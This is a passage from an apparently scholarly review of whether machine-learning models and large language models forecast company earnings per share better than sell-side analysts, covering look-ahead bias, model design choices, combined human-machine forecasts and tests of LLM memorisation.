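Van Binsbergen and colleagues had come close to showing this themselves. Because their returns looked large by the usual standards, they also calculated the returns from using the earnings that companies later announced in place of the random forest's forecasts. Those returns were many times larger. They offered this as context for their own 1.54%, but it also means that a small part of that future information would have been enough to produce that return.

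The original authors corrected their 2023 paper in a corrigendum posted in January 2025, so both sides accept that the paper needed correcting. *Expectations Matter* (Campbell, Ham and colleagues, 2025) cites the corrigendum alongside the paper and the critique. Any other result that used the forest's forecasts also needs a fresh test, including the finding that companies issue more shares when analysts are most optimistic relative to the model. The analysts' average optimism is unaffected, because measuring it takes only their forecasts and actual earnings.

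Frank, Gao and Yang (2023), in *Behavioral Machine Learning?*, summarise the critique as finding that machine forecasts of EPS were competitive with analysts' in accuracy. However, small gains in accuracy are hard to distinguish from the effects of small leaks of future information. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) reports that a random forest was slightly more accurate than analysts on average over 100 runs, but warns that the model may still suffer from look-ahead bias.

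### Most models lose to analysts

Researchers who build an earnings model make many choices that theory does not settle, and a published paper usually reports only a few combinations of them. Campbell and colleagues built models from all the combinations they found in earlier studies and compared each with analysts' forecasts. In the published version of *Expectations Matter*, 80% of the machine forecasts did not beat analysts.

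The details below come from an earlier draft, a chapter of Ham (2024), *Topics in Financial Forecasting Through Machine Learning*. The draft covers forecasts from 1990 to 2020 by 3,024 models, which took about five years of computing time to run. The models forecast EPS for the next quarter and for the fiscal year after the current one, which the company will announce in 12 to 23 months. They selected from 77 candidate inputs. The draft compares four versions of linear regression, random forests, and gradient boosting, which grows decision trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier trees.

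Ham scored each model with Bradshaw and colleagues' measure, the gap in absolute error as a percentage of the share price, but here a positive number favours the model. Next-quarter figures are multiplied by four to make them annual. Some choices mattered far more than others, and the table gives the average difference in score between the better and worse option for each.

| Choice | Better option | Worse option | Difference (% of price) |
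|---|---|---|---|
| Error the software minimizes | Absolute | Squared | 6.32 |
| Data for tuning the settings | Later than the training data | Random mix of years | 1.47 |
| What the model predicts | The analysts' error | EPS itself | 1.21 |
| Analysts' forecasts among the inputs | Yes | No | 0.68 |
| EPS divided by share price | Yes | No | 0.48 |

The first choice matters most because earnings contain extreme values. Suppose the consensus was 2 cents too high for nine companies and $2.00 too high for a tenth, which had a disastrous year. The single correction that minimizes the squared errors is the average excess, about 22 cents. It improves the tenth forecast a little but makes the other nine much worse. The correction that minimizes the absolute errors is the median, 2 cents, which is exactly right for the nine. A difference of 6.32% of price is about as large as a typical company's annual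 earnings, so many of the models that minimized squared errors must have been badly wrong. The same options came out best when Ham scored the models on squared errors, so their advantage was not just a result of scoring by absolute error.

Tuning means trying several settings, such as the depth of the trees, and keeping those that forecast best on held-out data. The standard method, cross-validation, splits the past data into random parts and holds out each in turn, so a model can train on earnings from 2005 and be tuned on earnings from 2004. Because companies share booms and recessions, the training data then contain information about the year being forecast, and settings that suit this easier task suit real forecasting less well. This leak is milder than the one Zhang and colleagues found, and it doesn't inflate the reported accuracy as long as the test years stay out of the tuning. In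 Ham's comparison, it made the forecasts worse.

A model that predicts the analysts' error only adjusts the consensus. If the consensus is $2.20 and the model predicts that it is 8 cents too high, the model's forecast is $2.12. If past errors show no pattern, the model predicts no error and its forecast equals the consensus. A model that predicts EPS directly has to reproduce the information in the analysts' forecasts before it can improve on them.

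Ham's tests of gradient boosting, the most accurate of the six algorithms, show how much the model depends on the analysts. Each row uses the best settings for that type of model.

| Gradient boosting model | Lead over analysts, next quarter (% of price) | Lead over analysts, following year (% of price) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts EPS without analysts' forecasts | None | 0.21 |
| Predicts EPS with analysts' forecasts as inputs | 0.09 | 0.54 |
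| Predicts the analysts' errors | 0.19 | 0.60 |

Without the analysts' forecasts, none of the six algorithms beat analysts on next-quarter EPS. When the models predicted analysts' errors, all six beat analysts for both the next quarter and the following year. Even ordinary linear regression led, by 0.09% and 0.15% respectively. This partly supports Zhang and colleagues, since a simple linear model was enough to beat analysts. But gradient boosting's lead for the following year was four times that of linear regression, so nonlinear relationships matter at that horizon.

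The random forest did less well. When Ham gave it the analysts' forecasts and had it predict EPS directly, as van Binsbergen and colleagues did, it was less accurate than analysts for the next quarter and no more accurate for the following year. Ham measured absolute errors, and de Silva and Thesmar's combined forest did beat analysts on squared errors, so the forest's result depends on the measure and the sample. Ham's result is still a reason for caution about van Binsbergen and colleagues' 2023 design, which predicted EPS directly and used trees that minimize squared errors, two of the choices that reduced accuracy the most in Ham's comparison.

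The 80% figure counts every combination equally, including many that a competent researcher would drop after a first look at the results. The share would change with a different list of options, so it isn't the chance that a given machine forecast will fail. In the draft, models consistently beat analysts when they minimized absolute errors, were tuned on later data and predicted the analysts' errors.

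Choosing the best of 3,024 models after seeing the results uses hindsight. Campbell and colleagues respond by showing that the best choices remained stable over time, and in Ham's draft the winners in each decade shared the same main features. A researcher who had picked a model on one decade's results would therefore have picked a good one for the next. But the early years still compare analysts with methods that did not yet exist. Breiman published the random forest and Friedman published gradient boosting in 2001, so neither method could have competed with analysts in 1990. The most recent years are therefore the best evidence on whether machines beat analysts now.

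### Why the lead has narrowed

In Ham's draft, the best model's lead over analysts shrank in the last decade to about half its average for the whole period. The lead is again a percentage of the share price, with next-quarter figures multiplied by four.

| Companies and period | Next quarter | Following year |
|---|---|---|
| All companies, whole period | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| All companies, December 2010 to December 2020 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
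| Smallest fifth, whole period | 0.57 | 1.71 |
| Largest fifth, whole period | 0.06 | 0.06 |

On a $10 share, the machine forecast's lead over the consensus for the following year was 17 cents among the smallest companies and less than 1 cent among the largest. The largest fifth of companies made up 87% of the market's total value, so the choice of forecast hardly matters for most of the money in US shares. The lead also grew with the horizon, as it did in the comparisons with the random walk. It was 0.09% of price one month before the announcement, 0.27% at three months and 0.67% at 19 months, then fell to 0.57% at 23 months.

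According to the published version, the errors that the best model corrects mostly relate to analysts' past errors, the level of earnings they forecast and the share price. For example, if analysts' forecast for a company was too high last year, the model can lower this year's forecast because it is likely to be too high again. These patterns include both linear and nonlinear relationships. Share prices already reflect most of the corrections, which suggests that investors have largely learned them.

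A model that corrects analysts' predictable errors helps less as analysts make fewer of them. Ham finds signs of such improvement even in a comparison with the random walk. Analysts' lead over the random walk on next-quarter EPS grew from 1.65% of price in the first decade of the sample to 2.12% in the last. On the following year's EPS, it grew from 0.52% to 2.17%. The formula for a random walk never changes, so either analysts improved or companies' earnings became less like a random walk. Analysts also gained on a gradient boosting model that had company data but no analysts' forecasts, which points more towards the first explanation.

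Ham suspects that analysts now use machine learning to remove some of their own errors. The draft acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial. Analyst and machine forecasts have converged, and a few people who advised Wall Street recall such work from the 1990s. If Ham is right, the analyst consensus already includes some of the gains from machine learning, and comparing it with a model's forecasts no longer measures human judgment alone.

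Small companies are the exception, probably because analysts put less effort into them. Ham cites Harford and colleagues (2019), who argue that employers give less weight to accuracy on small companies when they judge analysts. Small companies also tend to have fewer analysts, so averaging the forecasts removes less noise. In Ham's regressions, the model's lead was also larger for companies with more lines of business and more volatile share prices. For the following year's EPS, it was larger for companies that were raising outside money, which fits with analysts being optimistic when their banks want to sell shares.

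The best model's lead over analysts fell sharply around the end of US recessions, when analysts could see a recovery coming but the model was still applying patterns from its training years. Ham added the four measures of the US economy that van Binsbergen and colleagues had used, but they brought no noticeable improvement, even during recessions.

Frank, Gao and Yang found a sharper change, mainly using ridge regression (a linear regression that shrinks its weights towards zero), gradient boosting and random forests. Over 1986–2019 the machine forecasts had a 7% lower MSE than analysts' forecasts, but after 2013 the analysts were more accurate. They split the sample at 2013 because scikit-learn, a free library that made these methods easy to use, had reached a stable version in 2012, and they attribute the reversal to analysts adopting the same methods. They also tested the machine forecasts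 for bias, and the results complicate the usual account of human error.

Frank and colleagues found that machine forecasts were less accurate than analysts' after 2013, while Ham's best model was still more accurate, by a statistically significant margin, in the ten years to 2020. Frank and colleagues use squared errors, so a few very large misses can decide the result, while Ham's figures use absolute errors. Ham also reports the best of 3,024 models, and an investor would have needed to know in advance which one that was. A model with ordinary settings may well have lost its lead over analysts in the 2010s while a carefully designed one kept a small lead.

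### Models built from complete financial statements

Other studies give the model more accounting data. A regression like the one by Hou, van Dijk and Zhang uses a handful of figures from a company's accounts, chosen in advance. Machine learning models can use hundreds and learn from past data which ones help predict earnings. Most of these studies compare machine learning with other models instead of analysts, so they don't show whether it beats analysts.

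Hess, Simon and Weibels (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Earnings Forecasts*, used every financial statement item in Compustat, a large database of company accounts, to forecast annual EPS one to five years ahead. They averaged the forecasts of random forests, two kinds of boosted trees and a neural network, and compared the result with an average of four traditional linear models, including Hou and colleagues' regression. The machine learning average was about 11% more accurate at one year and about 6% more accurate at five. Its advantage was largest for companies at the beginning and end of their life cycle, whose earnings are the hardest to forecast.

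Hess and colleagues then fitted a linear regression to the machine's own forecasts to see how much of them a simple equation could reproduce. It explained 90–94% of the variation one year ahead. Allowing pairs of items to interact, so that the effect of debt could depend on profit, for example, added 3–4 percentage points. The machine was therefore close to a linear model with many more inputs, which helps to explain why Zhang and colleagues could match a forest with linear models. The linear approximation was less accurate at longer horizons.

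The relative importance of the inputs also changed with the forecast horizon. Items from the income statement, which records sales, costs and profit, accounted for about 66% of the inputs' total importance in one-year forecasts and 47% in five-year forecasts. The share of the balance sheet, which lists what a company owns and owes, rose from 19% to 37%. Net income lost half its importance, while profit before interest and tax kept its share. Hess and colleagues suggest that figures that are harder for managers to manipulate become more useful in longer-range forecasts.

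*Fundamental Analysis via Machine Learning* (Cao and You, 2024) applies machine learning to items from company accounts. Hess and colleagues cite it as evidence that machine learning forecasts earnings more accurately than traditional linear models. Ham lists an earlier draft among the studies in which models also beat analysts one to three years ahead. But Hess and colleagues object that Cao and You tuned their models with ordinary cross-validation, which mixes data from different years and leaks information. Ham's evidence suggests this would have made the models less accurate, not more, provided the test years stayed separate.

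The direction of earnings is easier to predict than their level. In *Predicting Future Earnings Changes Using Machine Learning and Detailed Financial Data*, Chen, Cho, Dou and Lev (2022) predicted only whether a company's earnings would rise or fall in the following year, using the detailed data that US companies file in machine-readable form. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen company whose earnings rose a higher chance of a rise than one whose earnings fell. Their models scored between 67.5% and 68.7%, against a benchmark of 50% for guessing. According to Hess and colleagues, when Chen and colleagues predicted the level of earnings from 24 variables as a side test, their model did worse than a random walk.

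The table compares these studies. A result on share returns or the direction of earnings does not show that a model forecasts EPS better than analysts do.

| Study | Quantity forecast | Period or horizon | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Binsbergen and colleagues | EPS | 1986–2019, one quarter to two years ahead | Analysts | Squared error 2–8% lower, from a model with look-ahead bias |
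| van Binsbergen and colleagues | Share returns | 1986–2019, monthly | Five risk factors | Abnormal return of 1.54% a month, since overturned |
| Zhang and colleagues | EPS and share returns | Re-test of the 2023 study | The 2023 forest and linear models | Abnormal return disappears; linear models as accurate |
| Campbell and colleagues | EPS | 1990–2020 in the draft, next quarter and following year | Analysts | 80% of models fail; the best one wins, mainly on small companies |
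| Frank and colleagues | EPS | 1986–2019 | Analysts | Squared error 7% lower overall; analysts ahead after 2013 |
| Cao and You | Earnings | One to three years ahead | Linear models and analysts | More accurate than both |
| Hess and colleagues | EPS | One to five years ahead | Linear models | 11% more accurate at one year, 6% at five |
| Chen and colleagues | Direction of the change in earnings | One year ahead | Chance | AUC of about 68%, against 50% for guessing |

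## What do analysts know that the models miss?

None of Ham's algorithms could beat analysts on next-quarter EPS without analysts' forecasts among their inputs. Those forecasts must therefore contain information that a model cannot extract from accounts and share prices. Two large studies try to identify that information by building a model without the forecasts, comparing it with analysts case by case, and examining where it does worse. One covers the share prices of US-listed companies and the other EPS in 47 markets.

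### A machine analyst for share prices

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an "AI analyst" to predict a company's share price twelve months ahead and compared its predictions with analysts' target prices. They chose prices rather than earnings because managers can adjust reported earnings, often to meet the consensus, while insiders have less control over the share price. This removes an advantage that analysts have in contests over EPS, but it also means the results provide little direct evidence about earnings forecasts. The published paper describes the predicted quantity as the share's return, which is equivalent because today's price is known.

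Cao and colleagues' 2022 draft covers 948,054 target prices that 11,341 analysts issued for 6,190 companies between 1996 and 2018. The machine's forecasts start in 2001. Each time an analyst issued a target price, the machine made its own forecast from public information up to the day before. Past earnings of the company and its industry contributed 24% of the machine's accuracy, and company characteristics such as profitability and debt contributed 22%. Industry conditions and the state of the economy contributed about 17% each, the tone of the company's regulatory filings 10%, and past share returns 9.5%.

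They tried lasso and elastic net, which are linear regressions that drop or shrink weak inputs; support vector regression, a linear method that concentrates on the cases with the largest errors; and LSTM, a neural network designed for data in time order. The final version combines LSTM with the two tree-based methods.

| Model | Target prices that were closer than the model's forecast |
|---|---|
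| Lasso | 75.6% |
| Elastic net | 72.8% |
| Support vector regression | 55.2% |
| Gradient boosting | 47.1% |
| Random forest | 46.6% |
| LSTM | 46.5% |
| Combination of the last three | 44.2% |

In the published version, the machine was closer than the analyst in 54.5% of cases. Earlier versions put the figure at 53.7% and 55.9%.

Cao and colleagues kept improving the model until they were confident that it beat analysts as a group. This was sensible, because they wanted a strong model to study where it and the analysts each do better. But it means the 54.5% depends partly on when they stopped, so it isn't an estimate of how often a typical model beats analysts.

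The training window is a more serious concern. The model normally trained on cases from the previous three years, each with the share price twelve months later. If the market had fallen in one of those years, the window started three years before the fall. The market fell in 2008, so the window for a 2010 forecast ran from 2005 to 2009. But the share price twelve months after a November 2009 forecast was not known until November 2010. Unless Cao and colleagues left such cases out, a forecast for March 2010 drew partly on later prices, and a small leak of this kind can produce large trading profits. A leak would help the machine for every kind of company, so it matters less when comparing the companies where analysts do well with those where they do badly.

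### How much of the gap is bias?

In the 2022 draft, the median target price was 8% too high. To find out how much of the machine's lead came from such predictable errors, Cao and colleagues trained the same kind of model to predict each analyst's error from the machine's public data and the analyst's past errors, experience and broker size. They then subtracted the predicted error, so a $54 target predicted to be 8% too high was corrected to $50.

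The corrected forecasts beat the machine 48.2% of the time, up from 44.2% for the originals. The correction therefore closed 4 of the 5.8 percentage points between the originals and an even 50%, or about 69% of the gap. Cao and colleagues attribute that share of the machine's advantage to correctable bias and the rest to analysts' limited ability to acquire and process information.

The 69% includes neglected public information as well as optimism, because the correction used all the machine's public data and so also fixed anything an analyst had overlooked in the accounts. The rest may be partly noise, because the correction cannot remove random scatter and each forecast comes from one analyst instead of a consensus.

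In the trading results, the share due to bias is lower, at about half. Each month, Cao and colleagues bought the stocks for which the machine's forecast was more often above the analysts' targets than below them, and sold the others short. After adjustment for five risk factors, the abnormal return in the draft was 0.75% to 1.14% a month, depending on how far back they collected forecasts. When they used corrected targets instead, it was 0.39% to 0.58%. *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (IR Magazine, 2023), a later article by the same researchers, gives the main result as 8.08% to 14.19% a year.

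In the draft, all the significant abnormal returns came from the purchases. Analysts' targets are usually too high, so a target above the machine's forecast is weak evidence that the share will fall. The portfolio gave each share equal weight, so small companies counted as much as large ones. These returns need an independent re-test before anyone relies on them, given the question about the training window and what happened to the 1.54% a month reported by van Binsbergen and colleagues.

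The same comparison gives some evidence of individual skill. Analysts who had been in the more accurate half the year before beat the machine 47.9% of the time, against 41.6% for the less accurate half. The roughly 7% who had been in the top half for five years running beat it 49.9% of the time. Knicker and colleagues found no reliable differences between analysts in EPS forecasts, so the skill may be specific to share prices. It may also partly reflect which companies those analysts cover, since steadier shares are easier to forecast.

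### Where analysts beat the machine

Cao and colleagues ran a regression on 291,331 target prices to see what separates the cases where analysts beat the model from those where they lose to it. The regression compared each company with itself in other years, so permanent differences between companies could not drive the result.

Analysts did better against the machine when a company was small, when its shares traded thinly and when more of its value lay in intangible assets such as research, software and brands. When a company was 2.7 times as large, the analyst's chance of beating the machine was about four percentage points lower. A typical (one standard deviation) rise in intangible assets increased that chance by about three points. Analysts also did better when the company had heavy debts, which the draft uses as a sign of exposure to financial distress, and in markets where competitors'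 products were changing fast. The machine did better when the company had filed more 8-K reports, the notices that US companies must file when something important happens.

Cao and colleagues argue that valuing intangible assets requires industry knowledge, and that models handle unfamiliar situations badly because their training data contain few examples of them. Ham's best EPS model had a similar weakness and lost much of its lead around the end of recessions. More filings, by contrast, mean more public text and figures than one person can easily absorb.

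The finding on small companies can be reconciled with Ham, whose best model had its largest lead there, because that model took the analysts' forecasts as an input and corrected them, while Cao and colleagues' model did not use them. Analysts of small companies can have both more private knowledge and more predictable errors. Correcting their forecasts keeps that knowledge and removes some of the errors, while a model without the forecasts misses the knowledge. The models in the two studies also forecast different quantities.

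Some of what analysts know may not be in their published numbers. *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (2025) uses numerical representations of the text of analysts' reports to predict share returns. Buying the shares with the highest predicted returns and selling short those with the lowest earned 1.04% a month, of which 0.68% was abnormal return. The text predicted returns best for large, mature companies and when the analyst was skilled and experienced. So analysts' reasoning seems to be useful even for companies that many people follow, although their target prices have the biggest advantage over a machine's for companies that fewer people follow.

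### What the combination gains

Cao and colleagues then gave the machine the analysts' forecasts, the consensus and details of the analysts' records. The combined forecast was more accurate than the machine's own in 54.8% of cases, according to a summary of the published paper by the investment firm Alpha Architect, and more accurate than the analyst's in 57.8%, according to the IR Magazine article. In the 2022 draft, the combined forecast beat the machine alone in 16 of 18 years. Ball and Ghysels' result for quarterly EPS is in the same direction.

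Analysts' forecasts added most to the combined forecast for companies with thinly traded shares, many intangible assets or volatile earnings. Analysts at large brokers did better against the machine than those at small ones, but they added no more to the combined forecast. Cao and colleagues take this to mean that access to AI could reduce the advantage of working for a large broker.

The combined forecast avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and about 43% of the machine's, according to LSU's *Man, Machine, and the Future of Work* (2025), an article from one author's university. An error counts as extreme if it is larger than 90% of those analysts had made on the same company in the past three years. The study's 2022 draft had lower figures, 76% and 32%, but it gives enough detail to calculate how often the combined forecast itself made extreme errors.

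| Who made an extreme error | Share of all forecasts | Of which the combined forecast also made one |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst only | 8.26% | 0.42% |
| Machine only | 9.95% | 6.32% |
| Both | 2.49% | 2.12% |
| Neither | 79.30% | 1.01% |
| Total | 100% | 9.87% |

Analysts made extreme errors in 10.8% of cases, the machine in 12.4% and the combined forecast in 9.9%. The combined forecast improves on analysts, but by much less than "avoids 76% of their extreme errors" suggests. It stayed close to the machine's forecast, so it avoided most of the analysts' extreme errors but repeated about two-thirds of the machine's. The published rates imply a larger improvement, but they also leave out the errors that the combined forecast inherits from the other forecaster.

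The machine was also closer to the actual price more often than analysts were, but it made extreme errors more often. A client who cared about avoiding such errors might reasonably have preferred the analysts.

### Satellite images of car parks

Analysts' chance of beating the machine rose by about one percentage point a year. They won 25.9% of the contests in 2001 and 51.8% in 2010, their best year. Cao and colleagues suspected that analysts were using better data and software themselves, and tested this with alternative data, which is information that outsiders collect about companies. For example, satellite images show how full a retailer's car parks are weeks before the retailer reports its sales.

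Data vendors started covering different retailers on different dates. Cao and colleagues used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change in how often analysts beat the machine for covered companies with the change for the rest. Their machine never received the images, so it served as a fixed standard. If the images helped analysts, they should have beaten the machine more often once coverage began.

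The arrival of the images made no significant difference on its own. Analysts improved only if their employers were also hiring AI staff, which Cao and colleagues measured by the share of AI jobs in each broker's advertisements. This makes sense, because an analyst can do little with raw images, or even daily car counts, without the tools to turn them into a sales forecast.

The evidence is thin, however. Only about 3% of the 51,468 forecasts in the test concerned companies with satellite coverage, and at least three-quarters came from brokers that had advertised no AI jobs. The result therefore depends on the few forecasts for covered companies from brokers that had advertised AI jobs. Those brokers may also have spent more on research of every kind.

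### Analysts and machines in 47 markets

*Does Better Information Favor Humans or Machines?* (Ye, 2025) extends the comparison of earnings forecasts beyond the United States. It covers 1985 to 2024 and includes only forecasts of annual EPS due within a year, the horizon at which analysts are strongest. For each analyst forecast, Ye produced a machine forecast for the same company on the same day. Ye built separate models for each country, from penalised linear regressions to neural networks, and retrained them each year on the previous five years of accounts, share prices and economic data.

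Analysts were closer to the actual result almost everywhere. They were more accurate in 88% of comparisons in the US, 80% in Japan, 76% in China and 69% in Portugal, the lowest figure for any market with at least 1,000 forecasts.

These shares probably make analysts look better than they are. In the US, the machine's average error was 6.4% of the share price and the analysts' was 1.6%, a gap of 4.8 points. In Bradshaw and colleagues' much simpler test, forecasts that repeated last year's EPS were never worse than analysts' forecasts by more than 2.8% of price within a year of the announcement. The samples differ, but a trained model should not do worse than repeating last year's figure. One possible reason for the larger gap is stale data. Ye intended both sides to have the same information, but the list of inputs for US companies uses share prices and returns from the end of the fiscal year.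 If the model follows that list, an analyst forecasting in September can use two quarterly reports and months of price changes that the model lacks.

Ye applied the same method in every country studied to find where analysts do best against the machine, not to build the most accurate model. Analysts did better in countries that scored higher on each of three national measures: a World Bank score for the quality of official data services, an index of government transparency, and an index of press freedom and public access to government information. For instance, a country 20 points higher on the 100-point data services score had an analyst win rate about six percentage points higher.

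Ye's explanation is that good information helps people interpret events. When a company's profit falls, an analyst with reliable news and statistics can judge whether the cause is temporary or permanent. The model applies the same relationship between inputs and earnings whatever the cause.

The comparison is between countries, though, and the indices measure official data and politics rather than companies' own disclosure. High-scoring countries also tend to be rich, with large brokers and more analysts per company. Ye controls for many company and economic variables but cannot control for permanent differences between countries, because that would remove the comparison. The machine's average error in the UK was 2.7 times the share price, which suggests that the data there mix pounds and pence.

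Between 2016 and 2022, analysts' chance of beating the machine fell by about half a percentage point a year. The fall was clearest in emerging markets such as Indonesia and Thailand, while the US win rate stayed fairly steady. From 1980 to 2010, analysts' chances had risen slightly. Ye attributes this to reforms that gave analysts more information to interpret, before digital data helped the machines. Cao and colleagues found that analysts gained on their machine between 2001 and 2018, but they measured share prices, and only in one country.

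### Two rule changes as tests of soft information

A rule change can be more informative than a comparison between countries because it alters one condition at a known date. Ye used the EU's MiFID II directive, which in 2018 began requiring fund managers to pay for research separately instead of through trading commissions, as they had often done. Brokers then cut analysts' pay and coverage. Ye treats this as a loss of soft information, which analysts gain by talking to managers and following an industry closely, and which no database records.

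Ye estimates that the share of forecasts on which the machine beat analysts rose by three percentage points in the affected European markets because of the directive. The estimate is four points without companies that had fewer than ten forecasts a year. Both estimates are statistically significant.

These results fit the theory but do not isolate the effect of soft information. Analysts with less money and time would forecast worse even if they had never relied on conversations with managers. Ye's equation also controls for industry and year, but not for a permanent gap between Europe and other markets. Over the whole sample, analysts won 77% of the contests in France and 79% in Germany, against 88% in the US, so the machine already tended to do better in Europe. Part of the three points may come from that older gap.

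Ye's other test concerns International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a common set of accounting rules that more than a hundred countries have adopted since 2005. Ye's main estimate is that adoption cut the machine's win rate by 19 percentage points, although standard accounts should be easier for a model to use. That estimate is implausibly large, since the machine won only about a fifth of all contests. A second method put the fall at 2.9 points, which is not statistically significant. Of the 44 countries in this test, 40 adopted the standards, leaving only four for comparison. Ye also describes the result inconsistently, concluding at one point that IFRS helped machines narrow the gap. The test does not show whether adoption helped the machine or the analysts.

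### When more information helps the machine

Cao and colleagues found that machines outperform analysts where public information is plentiful, while Ye found that analysts do better in countries with richer information. These results are compatible because Cao and colleagues counted the reports a company filed in a given year, under one set of disclosure rules, whereas Ye measured how open and reliable a whole country's public information is.

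The inputs of the two machines matter too. Cao and colleagues' machine processed the text of company filings, so each extra filing gave it more text to use. Ye's used only numbers, so a free press or a more candid annual report could help the analysts in that study but not the machine.

As in de Silva and Thesmar's decomposition, the analysts' information advantage depends on the model's data as well as on what analysts know. Some of what researchers call soft information is therefore text that nobody had yet given to a model. The rest, such as a judgment of whether a chief executive will keep a promise, is harder to give a model.

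### Why a combined forecast needs analysts

Adding analysts' forecasts to a model improves its accuracy only if analysts keep finding information the model lacks. In the earlier invented example for one-year forecasts, the model's MSE was 1,300 squared cents and the analysts' was 1,064. The analysts' private information had a variance of 400, their noise had a variance of 64, and unforeseeable events accounted for 900 of each MSE. A model that has learned the analysts' bias can remove it, then give the remaining difference between their forecast and the public-data forecast a weight of 400 / (400 + 64), or 0.86. The combined forecast's MSE is then 900 + 400 × 64 / 464, or about 955, which is lower than that of either forecast alone.

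Suppose brokers cut their research budgets, and the variance of the analysts' private information falls from 400 to 100 while their noise stays the same. The other 300 becomes variance that nobody foresees. The combined MSE rises to 900 + 300 + 100 × 64 / 164, or about 1,239, which eliminates most of the gain over the model's 1,300. If analysts stopped forecasting, there would be no gain over the model.

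The same loss would follow if analysts kept publishing but copied the machine instead of doing their own research. Cao and colleagues found that the average difference between analysts' forecasts and the machine's shrank over their sample period, possibly because analysts were using similar data and tools. That may have made analysts more accurate, but forecasts closer to the machine's can improve it less.

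An investor who runs a combined model uses analyst forecasts that other people have paid for. Brokers have so far supplied these forecasts partly as a by-product of other services, so the supply depends on someone paying for those services, not just on the accuracy of the EPS figures.

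## Do large language models forecast earnings better than analysts?

In published tests, large language models have not forecast EPS more accurately than analysts, even though they can read the press releases and filings that most numerical models ignore. GPT-4 had larger errors than the analyst consensus, and the strongest of 13 smaller models beat the median individual analyst on about 40–43% of results. A 2024 study found that GPT-4 was better than analysts at predicting whether earnings would rise or fall, but a later test on newer data found the reverse. Newer and larger models may do better.

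### How an LLM produces a forecast

An LLM is trained to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. To get an earnings forecast, a researcher usually prompts the model with the company's documents and asks for a number, rather than fitting it to past earnings as with a random forest. The model then generates its answer piece by piece.

Li, Tu and Zhou (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, used a typical prompt. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the text of a company's earnings press release, followed by its recent balance sheets and income statements in a standard layout. They asked first for the three sentences that mattered most for future earnings, then for the three most relevant ratios or trends, with calculations, and finally for next quarter's EPS, the direction of the change and a confidence score. Asking for intermediate steps before the answer is called chain-of-thought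 prompting, and it often improves accuracy on multi-step problems.

The method needs no earnings history, so it works for a company that listed last year. But the model has not been trained specifically to forecast earnings.

### Why past data give the model hindsight

An out-of-sample test is harder to run for an LLM than for a random forest. The training data of a 2023 LLM includes news from 2006, with reports of what companies earned. If the model forecasts 2006 earnings well, it may have memorized them.

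In July 2020 the photography company Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only Kodak's name, its ticker symbol and the date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. If they had shown the model the loan headline and asked for a forecast, the same answer would have looked like insight.

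The cleanest remedy is to test the model only on events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. The model can't have memorized those outcomes, but there are few results to score. Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, used frozen checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model whose training has stopped. Information these versions had absorbed from text before their cutoffs was associated with companies' later fundamentals and share returns, beyond what standard valuation measures captured.

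Masking keeps the old data but replaces names and dates with placeholders. It helps only partly, because a revenue figure can identify a large company almost as well as its name can. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), cited by Gao and colleagues, found that LLMs often reproduced economic and financial figures from before their training cutoffs almost exactly. Neither masking nor an instruction to ignore later information prevented this.

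Other researchers train a model from scratch on text written before a chosen date, which is expensive and produces small models. Koijen and Levy (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, add that even these models have a kind of hindsight. They use the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, which became public in 2017, so nobody could have built a "2015 model" in 2015. A good result from such a model shows what the text of the time contained, but no investor could have used the model then.

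### A probe for memory

Gao and colleagues' procedure, first drafted in December 2025, measures a model's memory instead of trying to remove it. For each company and date, they ask the model whether the outcome went up or down and tell it to answer "unknown" if it does not recall. The prompt contains no news or financial accounts. The recall score is the sum of the probabilities the model gives to "up" and "down", so a score near one means the model behaves as if it knows the outcome.

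They then test whether the memory affects forecasts that the model makes from real documents, using the regression

outcome = b₁ × forecast + b₂ × recall + b₃ × (forecast × recall) + error.

If b₃ is positive, the forecast predicts the outcome better where the model remembers more, which suggests that memory is leaking into it.

They applied the procedure to share returns on the day after a news headline and to companies' capital spending two quarters after an earnings call, but not to earnings per share.

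| | Next-day share return | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Cases before the cutoff | 91,357 | 106,994 |
| Cases with a recall score of at least 0.95 | 23% | 0.6% |
| Gain in the forecast's effect from a typical rise in recall | 32% | 12% |
| Highest recall score after the cutoff | Below 0.0001 | Below 0.00001 |

The fall in recall after the cutoff is the strongest evidence that the score measures memory. The regression is less conclusive. Recall of share returns was highest in 2020, when prices moved violently and any useful forecast would have been associated with larger moves. The link between recall and forecasting power lost significance after the cutoff, as expected if memory was the cause, but recall scores were by then so close to zero that there was almost no variation to measure.

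The model recalled share prices far more often than capital spending, probably because newspapers report share prices more. Earnings per share also get more coverage than capital spending, so in a test on old data the model may be recalling EPS rather than forecasting it. This look-ahead bias normally helps the model, so a win over analysts on old data is weak evidence that it forecasts better. The bias is less likely to explain a loss.

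### GPT-4 and the direction of earnings

The University of Chicago study *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models* drew the most attention to LLMs as analysts. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) gave GPT-4 anonymous balance sheets and income statements in a standard layout, without management commentary, and asked whether each company's earnings would rise or fall. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model was right 60.4% of the time, about 7 percentage points more often than analysts, according to Quartz. With a simple prompt, it only matched them. Its accuracy was similar to a machine learning model trained for this one task, and it did best against analysts in cases where they tend to struggle.

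The study scored whether a forecast got the direction of earnings right, not how close it came to actual EPS. Forecasts of a rise from $2.00 to $2.01 and from $2.00 to $3.00 get the same score if earnings rise at all. The measure may also favor a model over analysts, because Bradshaw and colleagues found that analysts seldom forecast a fall in earnings at long horizons.

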